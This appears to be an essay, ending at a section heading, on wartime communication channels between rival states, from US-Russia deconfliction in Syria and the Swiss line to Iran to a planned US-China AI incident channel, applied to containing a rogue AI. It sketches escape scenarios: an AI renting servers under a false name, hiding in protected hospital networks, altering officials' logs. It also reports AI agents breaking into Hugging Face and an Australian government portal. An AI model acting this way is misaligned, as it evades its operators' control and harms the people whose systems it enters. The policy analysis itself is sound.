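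The two militaries had agreed not to publish what they said to each other, which let Russia punish the United States in public without endangering its own pilots. A government at war could likewise announce that it had broken off all contact with the enemy while its technicians stayed in contact by telephone.

### A border along the Euphrates

On the ground, the two militaries kept apart mainly by using the Euphrates as a boundary. Russian and Syrian government forces stayed west of the river and the Americans and the SDF stayed east, with a few agreed exceptions such as al-Tanf. Each side attacked Islamic State on its own bank.

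In August 2017 Russia asked for a "zone of exclusive operations" on the eastern bank, 30 kilometres deep and 130 kilometres wide, and the Americans refused. Russian forces then began dropping shells and missiles directly in front of the advancing SDF. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Russian and American De-Confliction Efforts in Syria* that a strike on September 17 wounded ten SDF fighters. American officers had used the line to ask the Russians to cancel such strikes, usually without success.

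The two sides met in Jordan that month. The night before the meeting, Russian and Syrian troops crossed the river so that any new agreement would have to allow for them, and the Americans let them keep a bridgehead of a few square kilometres. A second meeting produced a detailed agreement covering the river as far as Iraq. Lawyers in Washington objected to some of the wording, and the Russian headquarters never mentioned the text again. Neither government approved it in time, but both forces generally followed it until they reached the Iraqi border.

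The two militaries did not strictly observe the river as a border. Even after officers agreed in November to give advance notice of crossings, Russian and Syrian aircraft flew east of the river six to eight times a day, by the coalition's count. One Russian jet nearly collided with an American fighter. Both militaries needed the border only so that their campaigns could continue, and it held well enough for that.

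### Khasham

On the night of February 7, 2018, about 300 to 500 fighters with tanks and artillery attacked an SDF post near the town of Khasham, where American special forces were stationed. The attackers came from the bridgehead that the Americans had conceded, and included Russians working for the Wagner Group, a private military company.

The line between the American and Russian militaries was working. American officers had watched the force gather for a week and had reminded the Russians that Americans were at the post. They called again when the shelling began, and the Russian officers said the attackers were not theirs. Aircraft and artillery then struck the attackers for more than three hours. Estimates of the dead run from dozens to hundreds. In U.S. Central Command's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018), the American air commander said the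 line had stayed open before, during and after the battle and that the conversations were "professional". He refused to say who the attackers were.

It is still unclear whether the Russian officers were lying. Hamilton thinks Russia probably approved the attack or at least knew about it. Weiss and Ng think Wagner, which had a commercial interest in Syrian oil and gas, may not have coordinated properly with local commanders, but they say public information cannot settle the question.

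The line between American and Russian officers could not stop a deliberate attack. In June 2016, Russian aircraft bombed al-Tanf, American officers used the line to call them off, and Russian planes returned 90 minutes later. At Deir ez-Zor, by contrast, the Americans had made a mistake and wanted to correct it. A message between enemies about an AI would probably follow the same pattern. It could help if the AI had escaped everyone's control, but a state using the AI as a weapon would ignore it.

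Russia's denial had one useful effect at Khasham. Because Russian officers had disowned the attackers, the Americans could destroy them without attacking Russia's armed forces, and Russia did not retaliate. Similarly, a state that denied controlling an AI would find it hard to object if an enemy harmed by the AI deleted every copy within reach, even if that enemy did not believe the denial.

### Why joint targeting failed

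In the summer of 2016, John Kerry, the US secretary of state, proposed much closer cooperation than the telephone line. If a ceasefire between Assad and the rebels lasted a week, the United States and Russia would share targeting data and coordinate airstrikes on terrorist groups from a joint operations center. In return, Russia would make Assad stop bombing moderate rebels in agreed zones. The White House supported the plan, but the Pentagon and the CIA opposed it.

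The mistaken strike at Deir ez-Zor came five days after the ceasefire began in mid-September. On September 19, the Syrian military declared the ceasefire over. Aircraft, reportedly Russian, then bombed a humanitarian convoy, and the plan collapsed. The mistaken strike, which a call on the telephone line had eventually stopped, contributed to that collapse, but the two militaries kept using the line.

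Joint targeting would have required the United States and Russia to reveal to each other what they knew and how they knew it. The two governments also disagreed about who the enemy was. Fighters from al-Nusra, a group linked to al-Qaeda, often operated alongside rebels whom the United States supported. Russia treated this as a reason to bomb both, and the Americans were largely unable to separate the rebels from al-Nusra. The flight-safety rules did not depend on shared intelligence or agreement about the enemy, because an American pilot gained from avoiding a Russian jet in any case.

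The plan also depended on too many parties complying at once. If the United States, Russia, Assad's forces and the rebels each had a 95% chance of keeping to the ceasefire on any given day, the chance that all four would do so for seven days would be 0.95²⁸, or about 24%. The 95% figure is invented, and the calculation treats the parties as independent, although one violation would make others more likely. The telephone line did not depend on such joint compliance, and each successful call was useful even if the next one failed.

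Kerry had some reason for optimism, since the United States and Russia had agreed in 2013 on removing Assad's chemical weapons. Weiss and Ng point out that experts from both countries had first held several rounds of secret talks about the arsenal, and that the United States was then credibly threatening to use force. The 2016 plan had neither advantage. Enemies might therefore cooperate more closely against an AI if their specialists had worked out the details beforehand.

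### What Congress allowed

American law also favoured deconfliction over joint targeting. After Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2015 to ban bilateral military cooperation with Russia, and it renewed the ban every year through at least 2019. The secretary of defense could waive the ban in the interest of national security, but Ash Carter, the secretary in 2016, opposed the joint targeting plan. American officers were careful to describe their contacts with Russia as deconfliction, never as coordination.

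The distinction was hard to apply, because telling the Russians that the SDF was about to advance along one bank while Russian forces attacked along the other comes close to coordination. In the act for 2019, Congress clarified that the ban did not limit military dialogue "for the purpose of reducing the risk of conflict".

That wording would protect a call to prevent a collision. It is less clear whether it would protect an officer who told Russia how to recognize a rogue AI, since the purpose would be to defeat a common threat. During a war, a technician might also fear prosecution for helping the enemy. A government that wanted its staff to make such calls would need to authorize the calls in advance and say what staff could disclose.

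### American strikes that helped the Taliban

In Afghanistan, the United States helped the Taliban against Islamic State with even less communication, though the two had been at war since 2001. In the briefing about Khasham, the American air commander also said that his forces had released 321 precision munitions against Taliban targets in January 2018, up from 54 a year earlier, and that the pressure would last until the Taliban "reconcile or die".

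The Taliban and the Americans were also both fighting IS-K, which held valleys in the eastern provinces of Nangarhar and Kunar. In March 2020 General Kenneth McKenzie, the American commander for the region, told Congress that the Taliban had received "very limited support from us". That October the journalist Wesley Morgan reported in The Washington Post that an American special operations team had been using drone strikes to help the Taliban advance in Kunar. The team did this without talking to the Taliban, by listening to their radio messages to learn where they were about to attack and striking the IS-K fighters in their way.

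This was almost purely parallel action. The Taliban did not need to agree to anything, and the Americans disclosed only what the Taliban could learn from the explosions. The approach suited a situation where one side could watch the other closely, had complete control of the air, and could choose its targets alone. The two sides were also negotiating an American withdrawal, which they agreed on in February 2020, so enemies with no prospect of peace might not do the same.

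IS-K lost most of its territory in eastern Afghanistan by early 2020 but survived in small cells. In August 2021 it bombed Kabul airport, killing 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and in 2024 it attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. A rogue AI forced out of large data centers could likewise survive on scattered machines.

### Separation applied to a rogue AI

The arrangements differ mainly in how much each side had to reveal.

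| Arrangement | What each side had to reveal | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| American strikes that helped the Taliban | Nothing by agreement | Until IS-K lost its valleys |
| Flight-safety rules and daily calls | Where and when aircraft might meet | Through two announced suspensions and the battle of Khasham |
| The Euphrates border | Where its ground forces would operate | Until both forces reached Iraq, with frequent violations |
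| Joint targeting | Intelligence and targets | Never began |

The United States and Russia cooperated for years to keep their forces apart in space and time, but they never managed to choose targets together. Under a similar arrangement for a rogue AI, each state would clean only its own networks and would telephone the other to say when it planned to disconnect a region and which unusual traffic came from its own repair work. It would not have to say how it had found the AI or what the AI had damaged. These calls could stop one government from mistaking the other's shutdown for the start of an offensive.

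The legal boundary between national networks is clearer than the one between the two banks of the Euphrates was, but states at war constantly break into each other's systems. Each state would have to decide whether to withdraw its hackers from networks that the enemy was clearing of the AI. The enemy might mistake any who stayed for the AI, but announcing a withdrawal would reveal where they had been.

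Each side may also be tempted to push the problem across the border. The Americans complained that Russia and Assad made deals that let Islamic State fighters leave an area, and that some of them later turned up on the American side. A state could similarly drive an AI towards its enemy by making its own networks hard for the AI to use and leaving the connections to the enemy's networks open. Agreed safe areas can also be exploited. The Americans and Russians had agreed on a security zone with a radius of 55 kilometres around al-Tanf, and rebels sometimes used it as a base for attacks on Assad's forces. If two states promised to leave each other's hospital networks alone, those networks would be a good place for an AI to hide.

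Dividing territory between the belligerents fails when copies of the AI are in third countries. The United States and Russia were able to divide Syria, which belonged to neither of them, because both had enough force on the ground to make the division work, though only Russia had the Syrian government's permission to be there. Two belligerents could hardly divide the data centers of India or Brazil between them. If both sent programs to hunt the AI on the same foreign servers, they might disable each other's programs and harm the hospitals and banks that used those servers.

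Separation would then require a third government to remove the AI from its own networks at about the same time as the belligerents removed it from theirs. That government might have no incident of its own to investigate, and it would have to ask companies to switch off profitable machines based on claims by two states that accuse each other of lying. It would also need to hear the warning from someone it trusted.

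## Protecting powers and neutral messengers

States at war usually close their embassies in each other's capitals, but they seldom lose every means of communication. A neutral government can carry messages between them, and an officer can cross the front line with a white flag. Enemies have used such routes to discuss prisoners, ceasefires and threats. No one is known to have used them to pass on evidence about an AI. Such evidence would be bulkier than a threat and go out of date faster.

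### What the law leaves open

Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 requires a state to protect the embassy building and archives that an enemy has left behind, even during armed conflict. The article also lets the departing government entrust its interests and citizens to a third state that the host government accepts, as set out in the legal commentary *Breach of Relations and Protection of Interests*. Article 46 lets a state that has no embassy in a country make a similar arrangement, with the host's prior consent. Diplomats call the third state a protecting power.

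Reciprocity keeps most governments to these rules. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* describes a state's representatives abroad as "in a sense hostages", who may suffer if their own state mistreats foreign diplomats. This incentive weakens once both sides have brought their diplomats home, though each still has citizens in the other's territory.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 also have protecting powers check how belligerents treat prisoners and civilians. Additional Protocol I of 1977 requires the parties to a conflict to appoint protecting powers from the start. If they do not, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offers to help them agree on one and can act as a substitute if they consent. The ICRC counts only five conflicts since 1949 with protecting powers, including the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and, loosely, the Falklands War.

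Armies can also talk directly. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an envoy who advances with a white flag to negotiate is inviolable, as are his flag-bearer and interpreter. The enemy commander need not receive him and may take steps to stop him from gathering information. If an AI had disabled the radios on both sides, an envoy could still deliver a warning, though only to one part of the front.

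### Whether an AI agreement would survive a war

A peacetime agreement to report AI incidents would help little here if it lapsed when fighting began. In 2011 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules of international law, adopted articles on how armed conflict affects treaties. Governments and courts can draw on these articles, though they are not binding.

Their starting point is that war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. If the treaty has a clause about armed conflict, that clause applies. Otherwise, lawyers interpret the text and consider its subject, the number of parties, and the scale and length of the war. An annex lists twelve kinds of treaty whose subject implies that they continue at least in part, including treaties on the law of war, the environment, international watercourses and diplomatic relations.

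The International Law Commission's list of treaties that are expected to continue during armed conflict doesn't mention AI. An agreement to report escaped AI systems arguably resembles the environmental treaties on the list, since both deal with unintended harm that crosses borders. But Article 14 of the Commission's draft articles allows a state defending itself to suspend treaty obligations that are incompatible with its self-defense. A government could argue that telling an invader which of the government's networks were infected was plainly incompatible. The Commission denied this right to aggressors, but in most wars both sides claim to be the victim.

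The simplest remedy is to state in the agreement that it applies during armed conflict, but this would help only if the agreement were a treaty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for an AI incident line with China in September 2026, but that the summit that followed produced no formal AI agreement.

### False alarms and the ban on perfidy

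A government that receives an AI warning from its enemy has to ask whether the enemy made it up. The law of war offers limited reassurance because it permits ordinary deception, and Article 37 of Additional Protocol I lists misinformation as an example. The article bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, while intending to betray that belief. Pretending to surrender is a standard example of perfidy.

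Suppose one state falsely tells another that a rogue AI has entered its air defenses. The second state switches off its radars to clean them, and the first state's bombers attack. This is probably a lawful ruse, because the second state acted out of fear of an AI, not because it thought the law protected its radars. It would be perfidy, however, if the first state sent an envoy under a white flag to propose a truce for repairs and then killed soldiers who had stood down. If the false truce led only to stolen files or wrecked servers, Article 37 would not apply, because nobody had been killed, injured or captured.

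The law of naval warfare offers a closer model for AI warnings. The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement by legal and naval experts, treats an attack under cover of a false distress signal as perfidy. States could agree to treat false AI alarms the same way. The rule would deter only governments that expected someone to expose the lie, but a government that raised a false alarm might at least lose the use of the channel when it needed help itself.

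### Switzerland and Brazil in the Falklands War

Britain broke off relations with Argentina when Argentine forces invaded the Falkland Islands on April 2, 1982. Switzerland then represented British interests in Buenos Aires, and Brazil represented Argentine interests in London. Neither was formally appointed under the Geneva Conventions, but both carried messages.

One of these messages was delivered accurately but still left room for dispute. Britain had declared an exclusion zone of 200 nautical miles around the islands. On April 23 it warned Argentina through the Swiss that any warship or aircraft threatening the British force would meet "the appropriate response". The warning was not limited to the zone. On May 2 a British submarine sank the cruiser General Belgrano outside the zone, killing 323 people. Critics said the zone had implied that ships outside it were safe. An Argentine admiral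 later said that after the April message the whole South Atlantic was a theatre of operations for both sides, so at least part of the navy had understood the warning.

Two successive notices about an AI could cause similar confusion. If a state announced that it was disconnecting its civilian networks and then warned that it would delete the AI "wherever necessary", the enemy might not know whether to expect intrusions into its own servers.

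The ICRC's work in the same war was less ambiguous. The two navies accepted a neutral area at sea for hospital ships without a written agreement, and ICRC delegates inspected ships on both sides. The rules then in force barred hospital ships from using secret codes, to reassure the enemy that they were not spying. But the British found that unencrypted messages to the ships could give away the position of their fleet. An unencrypted warning about a rogue AI would have the same drawback.

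### The Swiss line in January 2020

Switzerland has represented American interests in Tehran since 1980. Within hours of the drone strike that killed General Soleimani in Baghdad on January 3, 2020, the White House sent an encrypted message to a fax machine in a sealed room of the Swiss embassy, according to The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*. The Swiss ambassador delivered it by hand to Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, early that morning. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn summarizes the message as "Don't escalate."

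Zarif reacted angrily, but on January 5 he asked the Swiss to carry a calmer reply. The equipment could send a page almost immediately, so most of the two days was probably spent deciding what to say.

Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq on January 8. It then sent word through the Swiss that its retaliation would end there, according to Asiae's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*. President Trump imposed more sanctions but ordered no further strikes. The Washington Times (2020) reported that a senior American official credited the Swiss with helping to "convey messages and avoid miscalculation". The official's claim is plausible, though the missiles had killed no Americans and neither government seemed to want a war.

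The messages did not reach everyone who needed them. Hours after the missile attack, an Iranian air defense crew near Tehran, on alert for an American counterattack, shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people aboard. A warning about a rogue AI could likewise reach a foreign minister while power grid operators still thought an enemy was attacking.

In 2003 the Swiss passed Washington an Iranian proposal for talks that covered possible recognition of Israel and action against terrorist groups in Iraq. The Bush administration rejected it and later called it a "creative exercise" by the Swiss ambassador, Tim Guldimann, according to Protagon's *Η μυστική γραμμή επικοινωνίας Ουάσινγκτον-Τεχεράνης*. Guldimann said he had only been the postman. A recipient that does not want to believe an AI warning could likewise dismiss it as the messenger's own work, unless the sender had signed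 it with a code that the messenger could not have produced.

The Swiss had more success in 2001 with a narrower subject. They arranged for Iran to help American soldiers who strayed across the border from Afghanistan, in return for a promise that the United States would respect Iran's territory and airspace.

### Carrying messages under fire in 2026

The channel had a harder test after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On March 11 Switzerland closed its embassy in Tehran because of the danger, and the ambassador and his remaining Swiss staff left by land. The Straits Times' *Switzerland closes Tehran embassy but maintains ‘open line’ between US and Iran* reports that the Swiss foreign ministry promised to keep passing messages and said it could do so from anywhere. However, the ambassador could no longer deliver them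 to the Iranian foreign minister in person.

Nobody outside the governments knows how much they used the Swiss line after that. In Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing*, Swiss security researcher Daniel Moeckli said that it was one of many channels and might have lost some of its earlier importance. Qatar, which had helped to arrange a ceasefire in 2025, refused to mediate while Iran was attacking it. A neutral country that has good contacts because it is close to the warring states may also come under attack.

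Egypt, Turkey and Pakistan carried messages through diplomats and intelligence services, but their channels into Iran overlapped. Lenta.ru's *Названы главные трудности в переговорах США и Ирана* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that American and Israeli strikes had also destroyed government communications and killed many senior officials, so the Americans did not know whom to approach or how. In March, Israel killed Ali Larijani, the security chief whom mediators had considered a viable partner. Egyptian intelligence then opened a line to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and proposed a five-day halt, according to Hindustan Times' *The Back-Channel Diplomacy Behind Trump’s U-Turn on Iran*. A state that kills its enemy's leaders may kill the people authorized to receive a warning about a rogue AI or order its shutdown.

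Pakistan, which represents Iran's interests in Washington, became the main mediator. The Associated Press' *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the US-Iran deal* reports that the Pakistani team relayed messages on a secure system and warned staff that a leak could mean life in prison. About two weeks of intensive contacts led to a ceasefire in April. According to Dawn's *How we got here*, Pakistan's prime minister announced that the ceasefire covered Lebanon. But Welti (2026), in *Switzerland’s former ambassador to Iran*, says the mediators had struggled to get the two sides to agree on its terms, including what Israel could do in Lebanon. Welti was promoting Switzerland as a better mediator, but the dispute over Lebanon did endanger the later talks.

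By June, messages were taking days. The Miami Herald reported that human couriers carried proposals to avoid revealing where the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was hiding, and that WhatsApp messages sometimes took 48 hours to arrive because Iran's connections were patchy. American officials complained that every piece of information he received was "dated", according to Outlook India's *Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei In Hiding; Slows US-Iran Deal Negotiations*. Al Bawaba's *Khamenei's influence takes center stage in ongoing US-Iran negotiations* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister denied there was a problem and said the government was in "continuous contact" with him. Each government had an interest in having its version believed, but using couriers would be a sensible precaution, since Khamenei's predecessor had died in an airstrike.

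On June 11, a plane carrying Qatari mediators was stuck on the tarmac in Tehran while the United States and Iran exchanged strikes. Qatar's emir spoke to Trump directly and persuaded him to cancel further attacks. Washington and Tehran signed a preliminary agreement six days later, after Pakistani mediators had spent weeks managing "competing drafts", according to Sayeed, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *High-wire diplomacy delivered US-Iran deal but hardest stage lies ahead, sources say*.

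| Route | What it carried | Time | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss fax and hand delivery, January 2020 | American warning to Iran | Hours | Few people received it |
| Swiss line, January 2020 | Iran's first reply | Two days | Probably the time Iran took to decide |
| Pakistani relay, March and April 2026 | Ceasefire terms | About two weeks until the ceasefire | Disagreement over Lebanon |
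| WhatsApp, 2026 | Messages between negotiators | Sometimes 48 hours | Poor connections |
| Couriers to the supreme leader, 2026 | American proposals | Days | Information out of date on arrival |

A list of infected machines may be useless after two days, although a ceasefire proposal usually still makes sense by then. If, hypothetically, a rogue AI doubled the number of machines it controlled every six hours, it would control about 26% more after a two-hour delay and 256 times as many after 48 hours. The 2020 line might be fast enough for a first alarm. The courier system of 2026 would be useful only for less urgent matters, such as the terms for reconnecting networks.

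### Neutral checks on samples and shutdowns

A messenger can carry evidence without understanding it, but enemies would probably also want a neutral opinion on whether it was genuine. The ICRC would be better suited to arranging the handover of evidence than to opening the files. It has access to both sides in many wars and a reputation for keeping secrets, but it is not a malware laboratory and its own systems are vulnerable. In January 2022 it discovered that intruders had broken into its servers 70 days earlier and taken data on more than 515,000 people.

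Specialists who respond to computer intrusions have the skills to act as technical intermediaries but may not stay neutral. FIRST, the main international association of teams that respond to cyberattacks, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Sanctions rules gave it reasons to do so, but the suspension cut off official contact through the association when the two sides most needed an intermediary.

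The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a procedure worth copying. After a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in 2018, its inspectors collected their own samples and sent them to approved laboratories. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but left the poison's name out of the public summary and did not say who had used it. Russia was not persuaded, and its foreign minister claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found another substance. The OPCW explained that this substance was part of a control sample for testing the laboratories. The day after the OPCW published its summary, Dutch officials caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the organisation's wireless network.

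A neutral laboratory could compare samples of a rogue AI from both states and report only whether they matched. Neither state would see the other's files or learn where they came from. But the laboratory would hold a working copy of the AI, and both states would have a reason to steal it.

The two governments might also compare lists of the internet addresses that had attacked them, since many shared addresses would suggest a common attacker. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let them do this without revealing the rest of their lists. Each side scrambles both lists with its own secret key, and the two can then match only the entries they share. Replacing each address with a digital fingerprint would not be enough, because the older type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values (2³²), and a computer that calculated a billion fingerprints a second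 could try them all in under five seconds. Even with private set intersection, a government could cheat by adding addresses it wanted to test, so the neutral messenger would need to limit the length of the lists.

Inspectors would have to be on site to check a shutdown. They could measure the electricity entering a data center, seal its backup generators, and report only whether consumption stayed below an agreed limit. The enemy would learn almost nothing about the equipment. But the limit would have to be very low. If a server with eight AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts, a limit of one megawatt would let a hundred of these servers keep running. Inspectors would also miss any site the state had not declared.

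There is a wartime precedent for such inspectors. The IAEA has kept experts at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant since September 2022. They have crossed the front line to get there, and the plant's Russian operators have at times refused to let them into parts of it. The agency usually avoids saying which side launched an attack on the plant. That restraint has probably helped it stay, but a government deciding whether to retaliate for an AI attack would want to know who launched it.

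### CATALINK

All of this depends on messages still getting through. CATALINK is a proposed crisis line for leaders of nuclear-armed states to use when ordinary communications have failed. The idea came from a 2019 workshop at Stanford University. The first study, the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), called for "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* describes the design's three parts. Officials would type messages on a small dedicated device called the Puck, which would deliver text within minutes. Software called the Broker would choose a route. If other networks failed or an intruder had compromised them, the message would go over a permanently active mesh network, whose many stations relay messages using several kinds of signal, so that losing some of them would not cut the connection. The designers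 want to use open-source technology so that rival governments can check it for hidden weaknesses. They also want several states to share the system because, as the institute's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) argues, a crisis may involve more than two states and existing hotlines are bilateral.

These features would suit a war in which an AI had entered the telephone network. Separate hardware would give the AI fewer ways in, and plain text would remove the risk of a faked voice. But the system could authenticate only the device and its user. If the AI had altered the logs that officials relied on, they could unknowingly send a false report over a secure line.

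The line's capacity would also limit what it could carry. Over a slow radio link of 2,400 bits per second, a message of 1,000 characters takes about three seconds and a 256-bit fingerprint of a file takes about a tenth of a second. A malware sample of 100 megabytes would take almost four days. The line could therefore carry a shutdown notice or a fingerprint identifying a known file, but a courier would have to carry the sample itself.

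Switzerland and Germany have agreed to support the project through 2027. The European Leadership Network says it is ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate, but the Institute for Security and Technology was still calling it a blueprint in February 2026. It is meant for leaders of nuclear-armed states, so Iran would not have had it in 2026. A cheaper measure that governments could take now, before a war, is to leave printed authentication codes in sealed envelopes with their likely protecting powers, to prove later that a message was genuine. An AI could not copy codes that had never been on a networked computer, but a spy in the embassy might.

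## The US-China channel for AI incidents

CATALINK is still only a design, but on September 25 and 26, 2026, the United States and China announced that they would establish a channel of their own for warning each other about AI incidents. No other pair of rival powers is known to have made such an agreement. The two governments reached theirs in peacetime, after three years of intermittent talks, and neither has said whether the channel would operate if they went to war.

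### From Woodside to Lima

The idea of an emergency line dates from 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting one.

The follow-up talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, said that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when the United States proposes limiting a capability. A duty to report accidents limits neither country's capabilities, which may be why they later found it easier to agree on a channel.

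In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal". The promise was relatively easy to make, because neither government had to tell the other anything or admit to a mistake. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest.

### The revival after Claude Mythos

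The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that many in government and industry saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm about Mythos had prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15 (Fudan University, 2026). One senior official said the channel's form was still undecided.

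Each side doubted the other's motives. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, questioned Chinese claims to have little interest in the most advanced AI. He thought China was behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen a different path. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

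On September 20, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and gotten into an Australian government portal, so the negotiators had real incidents to discuss. Bessent focused on creating the channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

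### The two texts of September 2026

The American and Chinese governments published separate summaries of what they had agreed. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces its wording. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

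| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |
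| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

The two versions agree closely on substance. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the difference in terms should matter little in practice. But neither government has defined what counts as an incident, and an official who wanted to avoid sending an alert could argue that an ordinary software agent was not "super intelligence".

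Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The channel is meant to give notice of incidents. Neither government has published anything that provides for a joint shutdown, or even requires the side sending an alert to switch off the system that caused it.

According to the Chinese summary, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. They have kept this work separate from the AI channel. Their working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

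### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On November 10, Bessent described the American plans at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries and said they would continue to compete, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026).

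A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. China's summary also left out the work on model testing and human control that Bessent expected.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he announced "joint guardrails" at the White House, again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of closer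 cooperation on AI.

Bessent was more specific when he spoke to CNBC, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. If both armies kept the promise, a military AI might be less likely to start an attack by itself, but the promise would not help them deal with a system that had already escaped its operators.

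The next session of the AI dialogue was scheduled for November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. In a November 24 commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The accounts of the Shenzhen summit by KJZZ, BigGo Finance and VOA mention no threshold for alerts, no named contacts and no procedure for replying, so the leaders seem to have left these questions to their negotiators.

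United Daily News also reports that the two governments were preparing the session within their economic and trade talks. This gives the AI dialogue senior leaders on both sides but exposes it to trade disputes. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the United States further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Export controls had already dominated the talks in Geneva, and the dispute could delay agreement on even a list of telephone numbers.

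### Company reports and a shared trigger

A government has to know about an incident before it can warn its rival. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Without such rules, Washington could tell Beijing only what a company had chosen to disclose. OpenAI's late warning to Australia suggests that the rules would also need a reporting deadline.

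The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. These were brief comments to a journalist, but the choice between the two thresholds would make a large difference.

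| Event in the other country | Unauthorized access as the trigger | Serious harm as the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads non-public files on a health statistics portal | Alert | Probably no alert |
| An agent breaks into a hospital's network and accidentally shuts it down | Alert | Alert |
| A rogue AI copies itself to servers it has rented under a false name | Perhaps no alert | No alert |
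| AI trading programs cause a market crash without breaking in anywhere | No alert | Alert |

Unauthorized access is the better trigger for containment because it can produce an alert before anyone is hurt, though it would also produce many more alerts, most of them about minor intrusions. Neither trigger clearly covers the rented servers, which may be the most dangerous case of the four. The governments could cover that case by adding a third trigger for any AI system that runs outside its operator's control, whether or not it has broken in anywhere.

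Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The recipient of an alert usually would not know which kind of incident it concerned, even if the sender did, so the channel has to work before the two sides agree on the category. Sisson adds that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders, so the channel's staff would need authority to wake them.

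### Technical staff and protected information

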